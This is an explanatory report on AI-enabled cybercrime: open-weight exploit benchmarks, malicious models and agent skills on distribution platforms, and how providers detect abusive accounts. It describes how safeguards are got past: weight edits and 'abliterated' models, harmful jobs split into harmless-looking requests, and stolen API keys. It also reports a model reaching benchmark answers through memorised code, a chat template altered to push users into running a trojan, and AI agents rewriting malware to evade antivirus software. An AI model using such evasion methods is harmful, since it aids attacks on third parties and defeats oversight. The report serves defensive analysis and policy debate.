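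Other testers got very different scores on the same benchmark. Z.ai's own figure was 54.4%, according to Baptista and Chen in Reuters, and CAISI's was 61.1%. Vonk explains that CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. The table gives results from four testers.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
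|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US model: 44.4% |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% |
| Anthropic | Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2: 0% |
| Irregular | 13 multi-stage attacks | 3 completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar test |

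GLM-5.3 looks nearly level with the leading models in Anthropic's figures and far behind them in CAISI's, mainly because Anthropic compared it with a model from April and CAISI compared it with the best US models it had tested by September. Matching an April model in August amounts to a lag of about four months, which is also CAISI's overall estimate. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

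The lag may be longer for attacks with many stages. Irregular, a security research company, recorded its best result yet for an open-weight model when GLM-5.3 moved between machines in simulated networks and repaired its own tools. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, eight months earlier. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, but it is rough because the two models faced different sets of attacks.

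Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores in a separate test, where GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can presumably spot what the testers changed. If a flaw has always been in a program, there is no clean version to compare, so the test may overstate the model's ability to find previously unknown flaws. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models.

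Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This confirms that the model improved quickly but doesn't show how its capability compares with that of closed models.

Anthropic also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against its own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells only hosted models and ended its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. As Vonk points out, its concern can be sincere and still suit its business. Part of the difference in results also comes from how the models are released, because the most successful attack altered the weights, which nobody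 can do to a model they reach only through Anthropic's servers. When Anthropic said that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", it did not mention Z.ai's two-week safety effort.

The main finding doesn't depend on Anthropic, however. Irregular used the official version of GLM-5.3, with its safeguards intact, and the model refused none of the attacks. AISI had also met little resistance from earlier open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again.

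### The case for releasing anyway

Supporters of open weights accept that criminals will use the models, but argue that the benefits are larger. People can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their own work and count on it not to change or disappear. AISI notes that some safety research also requires access to the weights. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change says the clearest argument for openness is preventing a concentration of power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the US to produce more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution. Both have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on.

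Open-weight releases directly benefit defenders. When guardrails on leading US models hindered Hugging Face's responders in July, the responders used GLM-5.2 to investigate instead. Because anyone can download an open-weight model, no vetting scheme can wrongly exclude a defender from using it. Z.ai also offers to scan open-source projects for flaws, although a company can provide that service without releasing weights.

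Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on strengthening defences. Uren's example is a hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The models' safeguards flagged only ten requests over more than 1,000 sessions. Because both models were closed, restricting open weights would not have protected those companies.

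This is a good argument against relying on safeguards alone, but a weaker one against delay, because a few months can help if defenders use them to fix flaws, as Anthropic's partners began to do with Mythos Preview. The hosted models in Uren's example also had weaker cyber safeguards than their successors, and their providers could at least have closed the hacker's accounts. Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on a private machine, where there would be no account to close.

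The supporters' strongest evidence is that no disaster followed the release of GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out in early October that the weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect. He went further, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Lambert's view that the lack of serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 weakened the case for banning open models.

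Later that month, researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities in widely used software that people began calling the month "Black October". On 29 October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. The next day, Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert still largely stood by the earlier argument but felt nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive period of repairs ahead.

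These events don't settle the dispute. The rise in disclosures shows that people are finding more flaws, but defenders using closed models find them too, and a disclosed flaw is not yet an attack. The absence of attacks traced to GLM-5.3 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because much of what the public knows about AI-assisted intrusions comes from companies that detected misuse of models they host, and nobody can monitor a model that a criminal runs privately in the same way. A better test would be whether serious attacks of all kinds become more common after a capable open model is released, though any increase would take more than a month to appear and would be hard to separate from the effect of closed models.

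Lambert and Saxe disagree about what holds criminals back. Lambert cites the research group Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox. To profit from this, a criminal would still have to put the page online and bring victims to it before Mozilla fixed the flaw. The need for these other steps may prevent harm even when a model makes the exploit easy to build. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most of the criminal economy back, and that privately run agents matter because they can help with many tasks at once.

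There is some evidence that criminals can't yet make full use of such help. In June, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*) that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing GLM-5.2, but that many AI-written exploits and malicious programs found in real attacks were not very good. Baker thought criminals still lacked the skill to use AI at scale. GLM-5.3, which came out two months later, needs less of that skill. When one of Anthropic's researchers gave it a day to attack a popular browser, it found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack, with under an hour of human attention.

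## Checking the models, files and add-ons that platforms distribute

After a developer publishes a model's weights, most people download them from a platform such as Hugging Face, which also hosts altered copies uploaded by strangers. Other platforms distribute code packages and add-ons for AI agents. Platforms need different checks for uploads that harm the person who runs them and uploads that help that person harm others. A malware scanner can detect the first kind, such as a copy of an image model that infects whoever downloads it, but it will pass a model altered to write ransomware if that model is safe for the criminal who downloads it.

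### How a model file can carry code

Developers share a trained model as a file, which other people's software loads to rebuild the model. Some file formats hold only data, mainly the model's parameters, while others hold instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer follows as it loads the file. The most common format with such instructions is pickle, which comes with the programming language Python. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is in effect a small program that can fetch and run almost any function on the computer. An ordinary model uses this ability to reassemble its parts, but an attacker can use it to steal passwords or take over the machine before the user has asked the model anything. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file that deletes everything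 on the developer's machine as it loads.

Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, stores little besides the parameters and has no way to call a function. GGUF, which many people use to run language models on their own computers, also limits a file to predefined kinds of data. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. Pickle's overall decline is smaller than these figures suggest, because the newer study leaves out older repositories.

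A data-only format protects users from code that runs as the file loads, but other contents of the file can still harm them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious GGUF models with a total of 2,428 downloads. In two of them, the attacker had hidden a Windows trojan in a part of the file that normal software ignores. The attacker later changed the chat template, a short script that prepares each conversation for the model, so that the model would ask users to run a command that unpacked the trojan. Safetensors files cannot hold such extra data, but models in that format also have chat templates.

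A repository can also contain separate code files. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that was a password stealer instead of weights. The stealer ran if users had set their software to trust code from the repository.

### From uploader to warning label

A careful platform would first check who is uploading. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, the marketplace for add-ons to the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. ClawHub did not verify anyone's identity, so it had no way to distinguish these accounts from honest newcomers in advance.

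Identity checks would also make impersonation harder. Underhill (2026) reports in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* that outsiders published on ClawHub under official-looking names. Antipov (2026) reports the same problem on Hugging Face in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. People who thought they were running the Qwen2 model were mining cryptocurrency for an attacker, and one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

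A platform can refuse pickle files, or the user's software can load only those that use functions on an approved list. Such lists also block harmless models. The list in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, blocked at least one model in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled. Their own tool, which creates a separate list for each library, blocked every malicious model in their test set but also blocked a fifth of the harmless ones.

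Most platforms rely on a static malware scan, which searches a file for suspicious functions without running it. Some attacks get past such scans by using functions not on the scanner's list. A sandbox run can catch these attacks because it loads the model on an isolated machine and records what happens, such as an attempt to open a network connection.

A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists signing among the site's security features, but ClawHub had only proposed it by mid-2026. A signature can't show that the publisher is honest, or that everything packaged with the signed file is safe. In a campaign described in ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attackers packaged malware with a genuine, validly signed program and used a stolen access token to add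 it to 20 real developers' repositories, where the record of origin would have pointed to a trustworthy developer.

The platform must then decide whether to publish the upload, attach a warning or block it. It should repeat the checks after every change, because the attacker behind the GGUF trojan altered the chat templates days after uploading the models.

### Missed malware and false alarms

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, took 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms in spring 2026 and ran them in a sandbox. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. One, which gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine, had gone undetected for three days and been downloaded 108 times. The table shows how many of the 41 each static scanner caught, and the false alarm rates that Qin and colleagues measured on a different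 set of models.

| Scanner | Malicious models caught | Harmless pickle models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 4% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 56% | 25% |
| Fickling | 80% | 99.6% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | Not tested |

Fickling's 80% detection rate is much less impressive given its false alarm rate, since a scanner that flags nearly everything will catch most malware. All four scanners' detection rates may also be too high, because the 41 models include only those that Ali and Case's own tool caught. The sample also included 21 files chosen because Hugging Face had already labelled them unsafe, which slightly inflates PickleScan's false alarm rate. Without those files, the rate would be about 23%.

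Even a much better scanner would produce mostly false alarms, because malicious models are rare. In Ali and Case's Hugging Face sample, about one model in 2,560 was malicious. A scanner that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless models would therefore raise about 26 false alarms for each malicious model. Their sandbox raised no false alarms on a test set with 252 harmless models, but by the rule of three its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.2%.

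False alarms on this scale probably teach users to ignore warnings. Qin and colleagues looked at Hugging Face's labels on 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories. A third had a "caution" label and 21 were marked "unsafe", but the researchers classed all 21 as harmless. One belonged to a publisher whose model had about 600,000 downloads a month, so the label doesn't block downloads. JFrog, a security company that also scans models for Hugging Face, found an "unsafe" label on a harmless test file named to show that any detection is a false positive.

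A clean result can be just as misleading. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), one scanner on Hugging Face returned "No issue" for files in a format it could not read. Sandboxes miss anything that does not happen during the test. Some of the GGUF models that Düzgün found misbehaved only when a user's message contained a particular phrase. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports that its sandbox missed no malicious models under its own threat model but missed 21 under the one used in earlier studies.

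### Add-ons for AI agents

An agent's add-ons, often called skills, are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts for the agent to run. Skills are riskier than most model files because an agent may already have access to its owner's files, passwords and accounts. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill gains all of the agent's authority once someone installs it.

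Early audits of ClawHub found that a large share of its skills were malicious, and *ASTELD* (2026) gives the figures from two of them. Later counts cover far more skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that confirmed malicious behaviour in skills from public registries. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports ClawHub's own verdicts as of 31 May. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports a count by the antivirus company ESET.

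| Count | Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ClawHub audit | *ASTELD* | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Expanded ClawHub audit | *ASTELD* | over 10,700 | over 824 | about 8% |
| Public registries | *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |
| ClawHub's own verdicts | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| ESET | Expert Insights | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.3% |

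ClawHub began scanning skills after the first audit and before its own count. In February, after VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious skills, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub approves skills that pass, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks downloads of malicious ones and rescans every active skill daily.

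The figures don't show that scanning caused the fall from 12% to 0.3%. The catalogue had grown more than twentyfold, and a few bulk uploaders accounted for most of the early malware. The methods also differed. An AI model, usually GPT-5.5, gave the verdicts in May, and nobody has published a human check of them.

The May data are more useful for showing how little the scanners agree. By then ClawHub used VirusTotal, a static scan and Nvidia's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. At least one of them flagged 52.8% of all skills, but 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one. Of the skills the AI reviewer judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector only 7%. No scanner flagged 24% of them, and there the reviewer relied on other evidence, such as where the skill came from.

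Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, conclude that a marketplace needs several kinds of check. Nvidia has an interest in that conclusion because it makes one of the scanners, but the data support it. The researchers consider a sandbox test the most accurate check for skills, though expensive to run on a whole registry. ClawHub's combined verdict was "suspicious" for 37.8% of skills, and a user who sees a warning on more than one skill in three is unlikely to investigate each one.

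Independent tests suggest that malicious skills still get through. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that one commercial scanner, Snyk Agent Scan, caught only 29% of the malicious skills in its benchmark, although 93% of its alerts were correct. In a collection of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86.3% included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the security firm AIR got a harmless fake skill past scanners from Cisco and Nvidia. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported more malware on ClawHub in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*.

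Skills can also turn malicious after approval. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned existing skills and later added code to steal passwords. One family of these clones had 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims may be much smaller, since attackers inflated download counts in the earlier ClawHub campaign.

Closing the original account also doesn't remove the copies. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found the same malicious skills republished under new names and accounts. In the campaign that used a signed program, the original account was gone by late November, but 487 public code repositories still contained the malware, 413 of them copies of other repositories. A skills directory still listed one of the malicious skills and showed that it had passed three security audits.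 Code registries had this problem before skills existed. Koc and colleagues cite a study of PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, which found that malicious packages remained available on mirror sites after they were discovered.

According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Anthropic lets companies with as few as two users install add-ons for Claude, but scans the add-ons for malware only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. Anthropic tells smaller customers to read the code themselves.

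### When the upload is a weapon

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". These models don't necessarily break the policy, because someone can remove a model's refusals without designing it for crime.

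No malware scanner can make that distinction. A model with its refusals removed need not contain any hidden program, and loading it does nothing unusual. Its weights are billions of numbers, none of which individually represents a harmful ability such as writing ransomware. The model may also be almost identical to the original, since Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses. A security tester and a criminal could download the same file. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, says the result is just "an answering machine", which understates the danger of a model that can write exploits.

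Agent skills are easier to judge than models because people can read a skill's instructions, whereas platforms have to rely on indirect evidence for models. ClawHub judged a browser skill malicious that openly promoted getting past websites' bot detection, even though the skill need not harm the person installing it.

The easiest evidence for a platform to check is what the uploader writes. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose title said it was "abliterated for offensive cyber", but left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same creator that had a milder title. The main effect of a rule based on titles is that uploaders choose milder ones. The rule may still help, because criminals have more trouble finding a model that nobody can identify as a hacking tool.

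A platform could instead send each new model a set of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. This measures how the model behaves, but not why someone uploaded it. A minimum refusal rate would also exclude some mainstream models, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which never had safeguards.

Comparing an upload with its base model avoids part of this problem. If the original refuses over 90% of harmful requests and the upload refuses fewer than 10%, someone has almost certainly removed the safeguards. A platform could also compare the parameters directly, but compressing a model or training it for a harmless purpose changes them too. Both comparisons require knowing the base model, and Lin and colleagues found that uploaders often don't name it. Hugging Face also does not ban removing safeguards, so a platform would need a clearer rule to act on the result, such as restricting altered versions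 of any model above a set level of hacking ability.

A platform could restrict a model by gating its download. Users have to accept conditions, for example, before downloading the abliterated GLM-5.3 files that remained on the site. This creates a record but won't stop a criminal who is willing to accept the conditions. Identity checks would stop more criminals, although anyone who passed could share the files.

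Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from distributing the altered models to everyone. If platforms refused to host altered copies, each criminal would have to remove the safeguards again, but only until another site hosted the copies, as other sites already do with many uncensored models.

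### What behavioural testing would cost

A rough estimate is possible for Hugging Face's 3.27 million public models. Ali and Case's sample of 105,000 models came from six weeks of uploads, which implies at least 2,500 new models a day. The estimate covers three tests:

- A sandbox run for malware takes 12.3 seconds for the median model, and 90% of runs finish within 35.5 seconds. The estimate uses these two times as the range for an average run and assumes that a machine costs $1 an hour.
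- A refusal test sends 200 harmful requests to each model. It assumes ten minutes on one graphics processor at $2 an hour, plus a tenth of a cent for another AI model to grade each answer. One processor should be enough for a typical model, since Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives figures that work out at about 11 gigabytes per GGUF repository.
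- A hacking test gives each model one attempt at 70 tasks like those of the UK AI Security Institute. It assumes $0.28 to $6.12 per task, the institute's costs for single tasks with two leading open models.

| Test | Cost per model | Whole catalogue | New uploads, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox run | $0.003–0.01 | $11,000–32,000 | $9–25 |
| Refusal test | $0.53 | $1.7 million | $1,300 |
| Hacking test | $20–430 | $64 million–1.4 billion | $49,000–1.1 million |

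These figures leave out engineering and human review, and they could be several times too low or too high. The largest models need many processors, while image and speech models would need different tests. But the differences in cost between the three tests are larger than these likely errors. Running every upload in a sandbox would be cheap, and testing refusals would cost about half a million dollars a year. The platform could cut that cost by sending fewer requests, since 20 would usually distinguish a model that refuses 90% of them from one that refuses 10%.

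Hacking tests are too expensive to run on everything a platform distributes, so it could test each leading base model once and apply the score to that model's altered copies. This would work for copies that only have their refusals removed, because that adds little or no hacking skill. Copies with substantial further training would need their own full test, since the training might have made them better at hacking.

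## Detecting abuse of hosted models and closing accounts

Unlike a platform that distributes open-weight models, the provider of a hosted model can watch how customers use it and cut off those who abuse it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes this work in six steps: detecting suspicious activity, investigating it, identifying who is responsible where the evidence allows, closing the accounts, improving the safeguards and sharing the findings.

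### From warning sign to closed account

A request for ransomware will usually set off the classifiers that block harmful requests, and the provider can treat the block as a warning about the account. But an offender can split a job into parts that look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian malware developer who used free accounts spread over 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions.

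Providers also look for patterns over time and across accounts, because a single conversation may not reveal abuse. A studio in China used Claude to pose as real people on more than 20 dating apps, where users paid to keep chatting. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The fraud was clear only from the whole operation, in which one company ran thousands of invented people and advertised them as human.

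Other leads come from outside the AI provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for romance, investment and gambling scams, and to make images of forged passports and legal notices. A messaging company may receive complaints from victims, who seldom complain to an AI provider.

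Investigators then review the account's activity to determine what the user was doing. A penetration test and a break-in can involve the same commands, so evidence such as a ransom demand matters more than any one command. Investigators also look for linked accounts, because an operation that loses one account out of fifty will carry on with the rest. In the dating case, Anthropic closed the studio's throwaway accounts and the ones its employees held directly.

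The provider can then use the case to improve its safeguards. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover more high-risk behaviour. Providers also share indicators, which are technical traces of an operation such as its web domains and network addresses. Anthropic told Apple and Google how the dating apps hid features from app store reviewers, and alerted the other AI developers whose models the studio used. OpenAI passed its findings on the Cambodian network to other companies and the authorities. Some of the network's conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, which suggests that some of the scammers were trafficking victims whom the police might be able to free.

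### How much harm came first

The table shows four of the operations in Anthropic's September report. All four involved Claude, but none involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

| Operation | What Anthropic found | Harm before the accounts were closed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | AI agents collecting leaked passwords and keys, breaking into companies and copying data | Over a terabyte stolen from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records; data stolen from about 200 customers of a software company |
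| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Attacks on hotel-booking and financial platforms, then on AI companies | About 26 gigabytes stolen from one victim; an AI vendor's access keys stolen; about 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| A French-speaking hacktivist, spring 2026 | One person attacking European political parties, media and their software suppliers | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; about 140,000 records stolen from one platform, including people's political opinions |
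| The dating-app studio, April 2026 | More than 4,700 AI personas posing as real people | At least 25,000 people deceived in two weeks, with about 2.36 million messages |

Anthropic gives no date for the first warning sign in any of these cases, so outsiders cannot calculate how quickly it responded. Some of the attacks were probably too fast for any human to investigate in time. In one, a ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Closing an account after such an attack can protect only future victims. Faster detection would have helped more against the hacktivist, whose campaign lasted a month.

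Closing an account also leaves the offender with whatever they have already built. The hacktivist used Claude to develop a search engine for stolen personal data, loaded it with tens of millions of records and published it on the dark web. Such a site can keep running without Claude. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem with a surveillance platform that a consultant built for Mali's intelligence service. The platform runs on local models, and the ban did not affect it.

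Providers sometimes find an attack before it does harm. Google found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and believed AI had helped develop it, the first such case it had found. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

### Why most flags are wrong

Like malicious models on Hugging Face, offenders are probably rare, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that a model has a million users, of whom 1 in 10,000 is an offender. A detector catches 99% of offenders but also flags 2% of everyone else:

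offenders flagged = 100 × 0.99 = 99

other users flagged = 999,900 × 0.02 = 19,998

share of flags that are right = 99 ÷ (99 + 19,998) ≈ 0.5%

Only about 1 in 200 flags is correct. Catching the one offender the detector missed would barely change this, because the false alarms come from the 999,900 innocent users. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only about 1 in 10,000 innocent users, instead of 1 in 50. If an investigator spent ten minutes on each of the 20,097 flags, that would take about 3,350 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

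A second automated check can reduce that work. If it keeps 90% of the flagged offenders and only 1% of the flagged innocent users, 89 offenders and 200 others remain. About 31% of the cases that reach an investigator are then real, but ten more offenders are missed. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag discussion of exploits, they will flag the same security testers.

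The provider can also start with a group that has a higher share of offenders. If 1 in 100 accounts that share a payment card with a banned user belongs to an offender, about a third of the accounts the original detector flags in that group will belong to offenders. Evidence about the account can therefore improve detection more than analyzing the conversation more accurately.

These figures are hypothetical, and the true share of offenders is unknown. But the calculation shows why a flag can be reason enough to review an account, though seldom to ban it without other evidence.

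### How the companies' reports compare

AI providers' threat reports differ partly because the companies see different parts of a crime. OpenAI could read the Cambodian scammers' messages, which suggested that they had contacted hundreds of targets and that some victims had lost thousands of dollars. It could not verify the losses. Google has more ways to find out what happened to victims. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity on Google's Gemini models, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations respond to break-ins.

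Microsoft and Anthropic each described part of the same espionage campaign. In July 2026, Microsoft reported how attackers used hotel WiFi to steal data and deliver malware to guests' devices. Anthropic later linked the method to a suspected Russian state group that had used Claude to build and run many of its tools. The group's AI agents rewrote its malware until antivirus software no longer detected it, so blocking one version might not stop the next.

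The companies also emphasise different kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that offenders repeatedly added AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. The Cambodian scammers, for example, also used ChatGPT for staff announcements and records of workers' debts. Google's more recent reports concentrate on automation. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covers the September edition. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several autonomous agents.

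Some of this difference reflects a year of rapid progress in AI, but the type of crime also matters. A romance scammer needs fluent messages more than an agent that can search a network. The difference also depends on which cases the companies choose to report. Anthropic says its September cases are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two political influence campaigns, so it can't show whether crime on ChatGPT has changed since July.

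### What threat reports cannot show

Threat reports describe only the abuse that a company has detected, and usually only part of that. The 832 accounts that Anthropic studied were a subset of its cyber bans, chosen because there was enough detail to analyse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The share among all criminals who use Claude may be lower, because someone who builds malware over many sessions leaves more to analyse than someone who asks for one phishing email.

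Nor can the number of bans show the total amount of abuse. If bans double, there may be twice as many offenders or the detector may have improved. Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't all see, and a provider could borrow their method of comparing two separate searches:

*estimated total* = (offenders found by search A × offenders found by search B) ÷ offenders found by both

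If automated detection found 500 offenders, outside tips identified 100, and 20 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 2,500. The two methods together would have found 580 and missed 1,920. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Careful offenders probably avoid both lists, so the true total would be higher. Outsiders would still learn more from a rough estimate of this kind than from a count of bans.

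When a provider closes offenders' accounts, it also can no longer monitor them, and it may not know whether they gave up, moved to a competitor or downloaded an open-weight model. OpenAI noted in 2025 that the offenders it banned increasingly appeared to use several companies' models, which makes switching easier. The dating-app studio already used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for images and suggested replies.

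### New accounts and stolen keys

Some banned users come back quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic also says that the Chinese company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and that the traffic quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Both were organised users with a strong reason to return, so these cases don't show how often ordinary scammers come back.

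An offender can avoid opening an account by stealing someone else's API key. Companies often accidentally leave keys exposed in published code or mobile apps. A criminal can sell a stolen key or use it for free computing, and the requests appear to come from the legitimate customer. The hacktivist ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen keys, switching among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

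Stolen keys make detection and enforcement harder. An account with years of normal use looks less suspicious than a new one, and closing it punishes the customer whose key was stolen. The provider can cancel the key instead, but the offender may have others. Some thieves set up their own AI services inside a victim's cloud account. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an attacker who did this with a leaked token, then tried to obtain more graphics processors.

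The same article reports Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. Providers may have succeeded in making access scarcer, but more criminals may also want it, and Google does report growing demand. Prices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Scarcity would be more likely if the number of accounts sold had also fallen.

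### Underground services and Storm-2139

Many criminals buy access from a reseller instead of stealing it. Some resellers claim to have built their own model. Security Affairs' *Google* reports that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private AI for malware and phishing, combined commercial and open-source tools. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes Luciferus, a service advertised underground in 2026 as "uncensored", and warns that its lack of guardrails makes cybercrime easier for people with little technical skill. But an advertisement is weak evidence that a service works, as Kommersant's report on the leaked Mistral-based service showed.

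Buyers on the underground market may not get the model they pay for. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. This kind of fraud makes the underground market less useful to criminals, but it also supplies it with more stolen accounts.

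A provider that finds the accounts behind a reseller can cut off many offenders at once. The reseller can then spread traffic over more accounts or switch to an open-weight model, although the forum users Hughes and colleagues observed found such models much worse.

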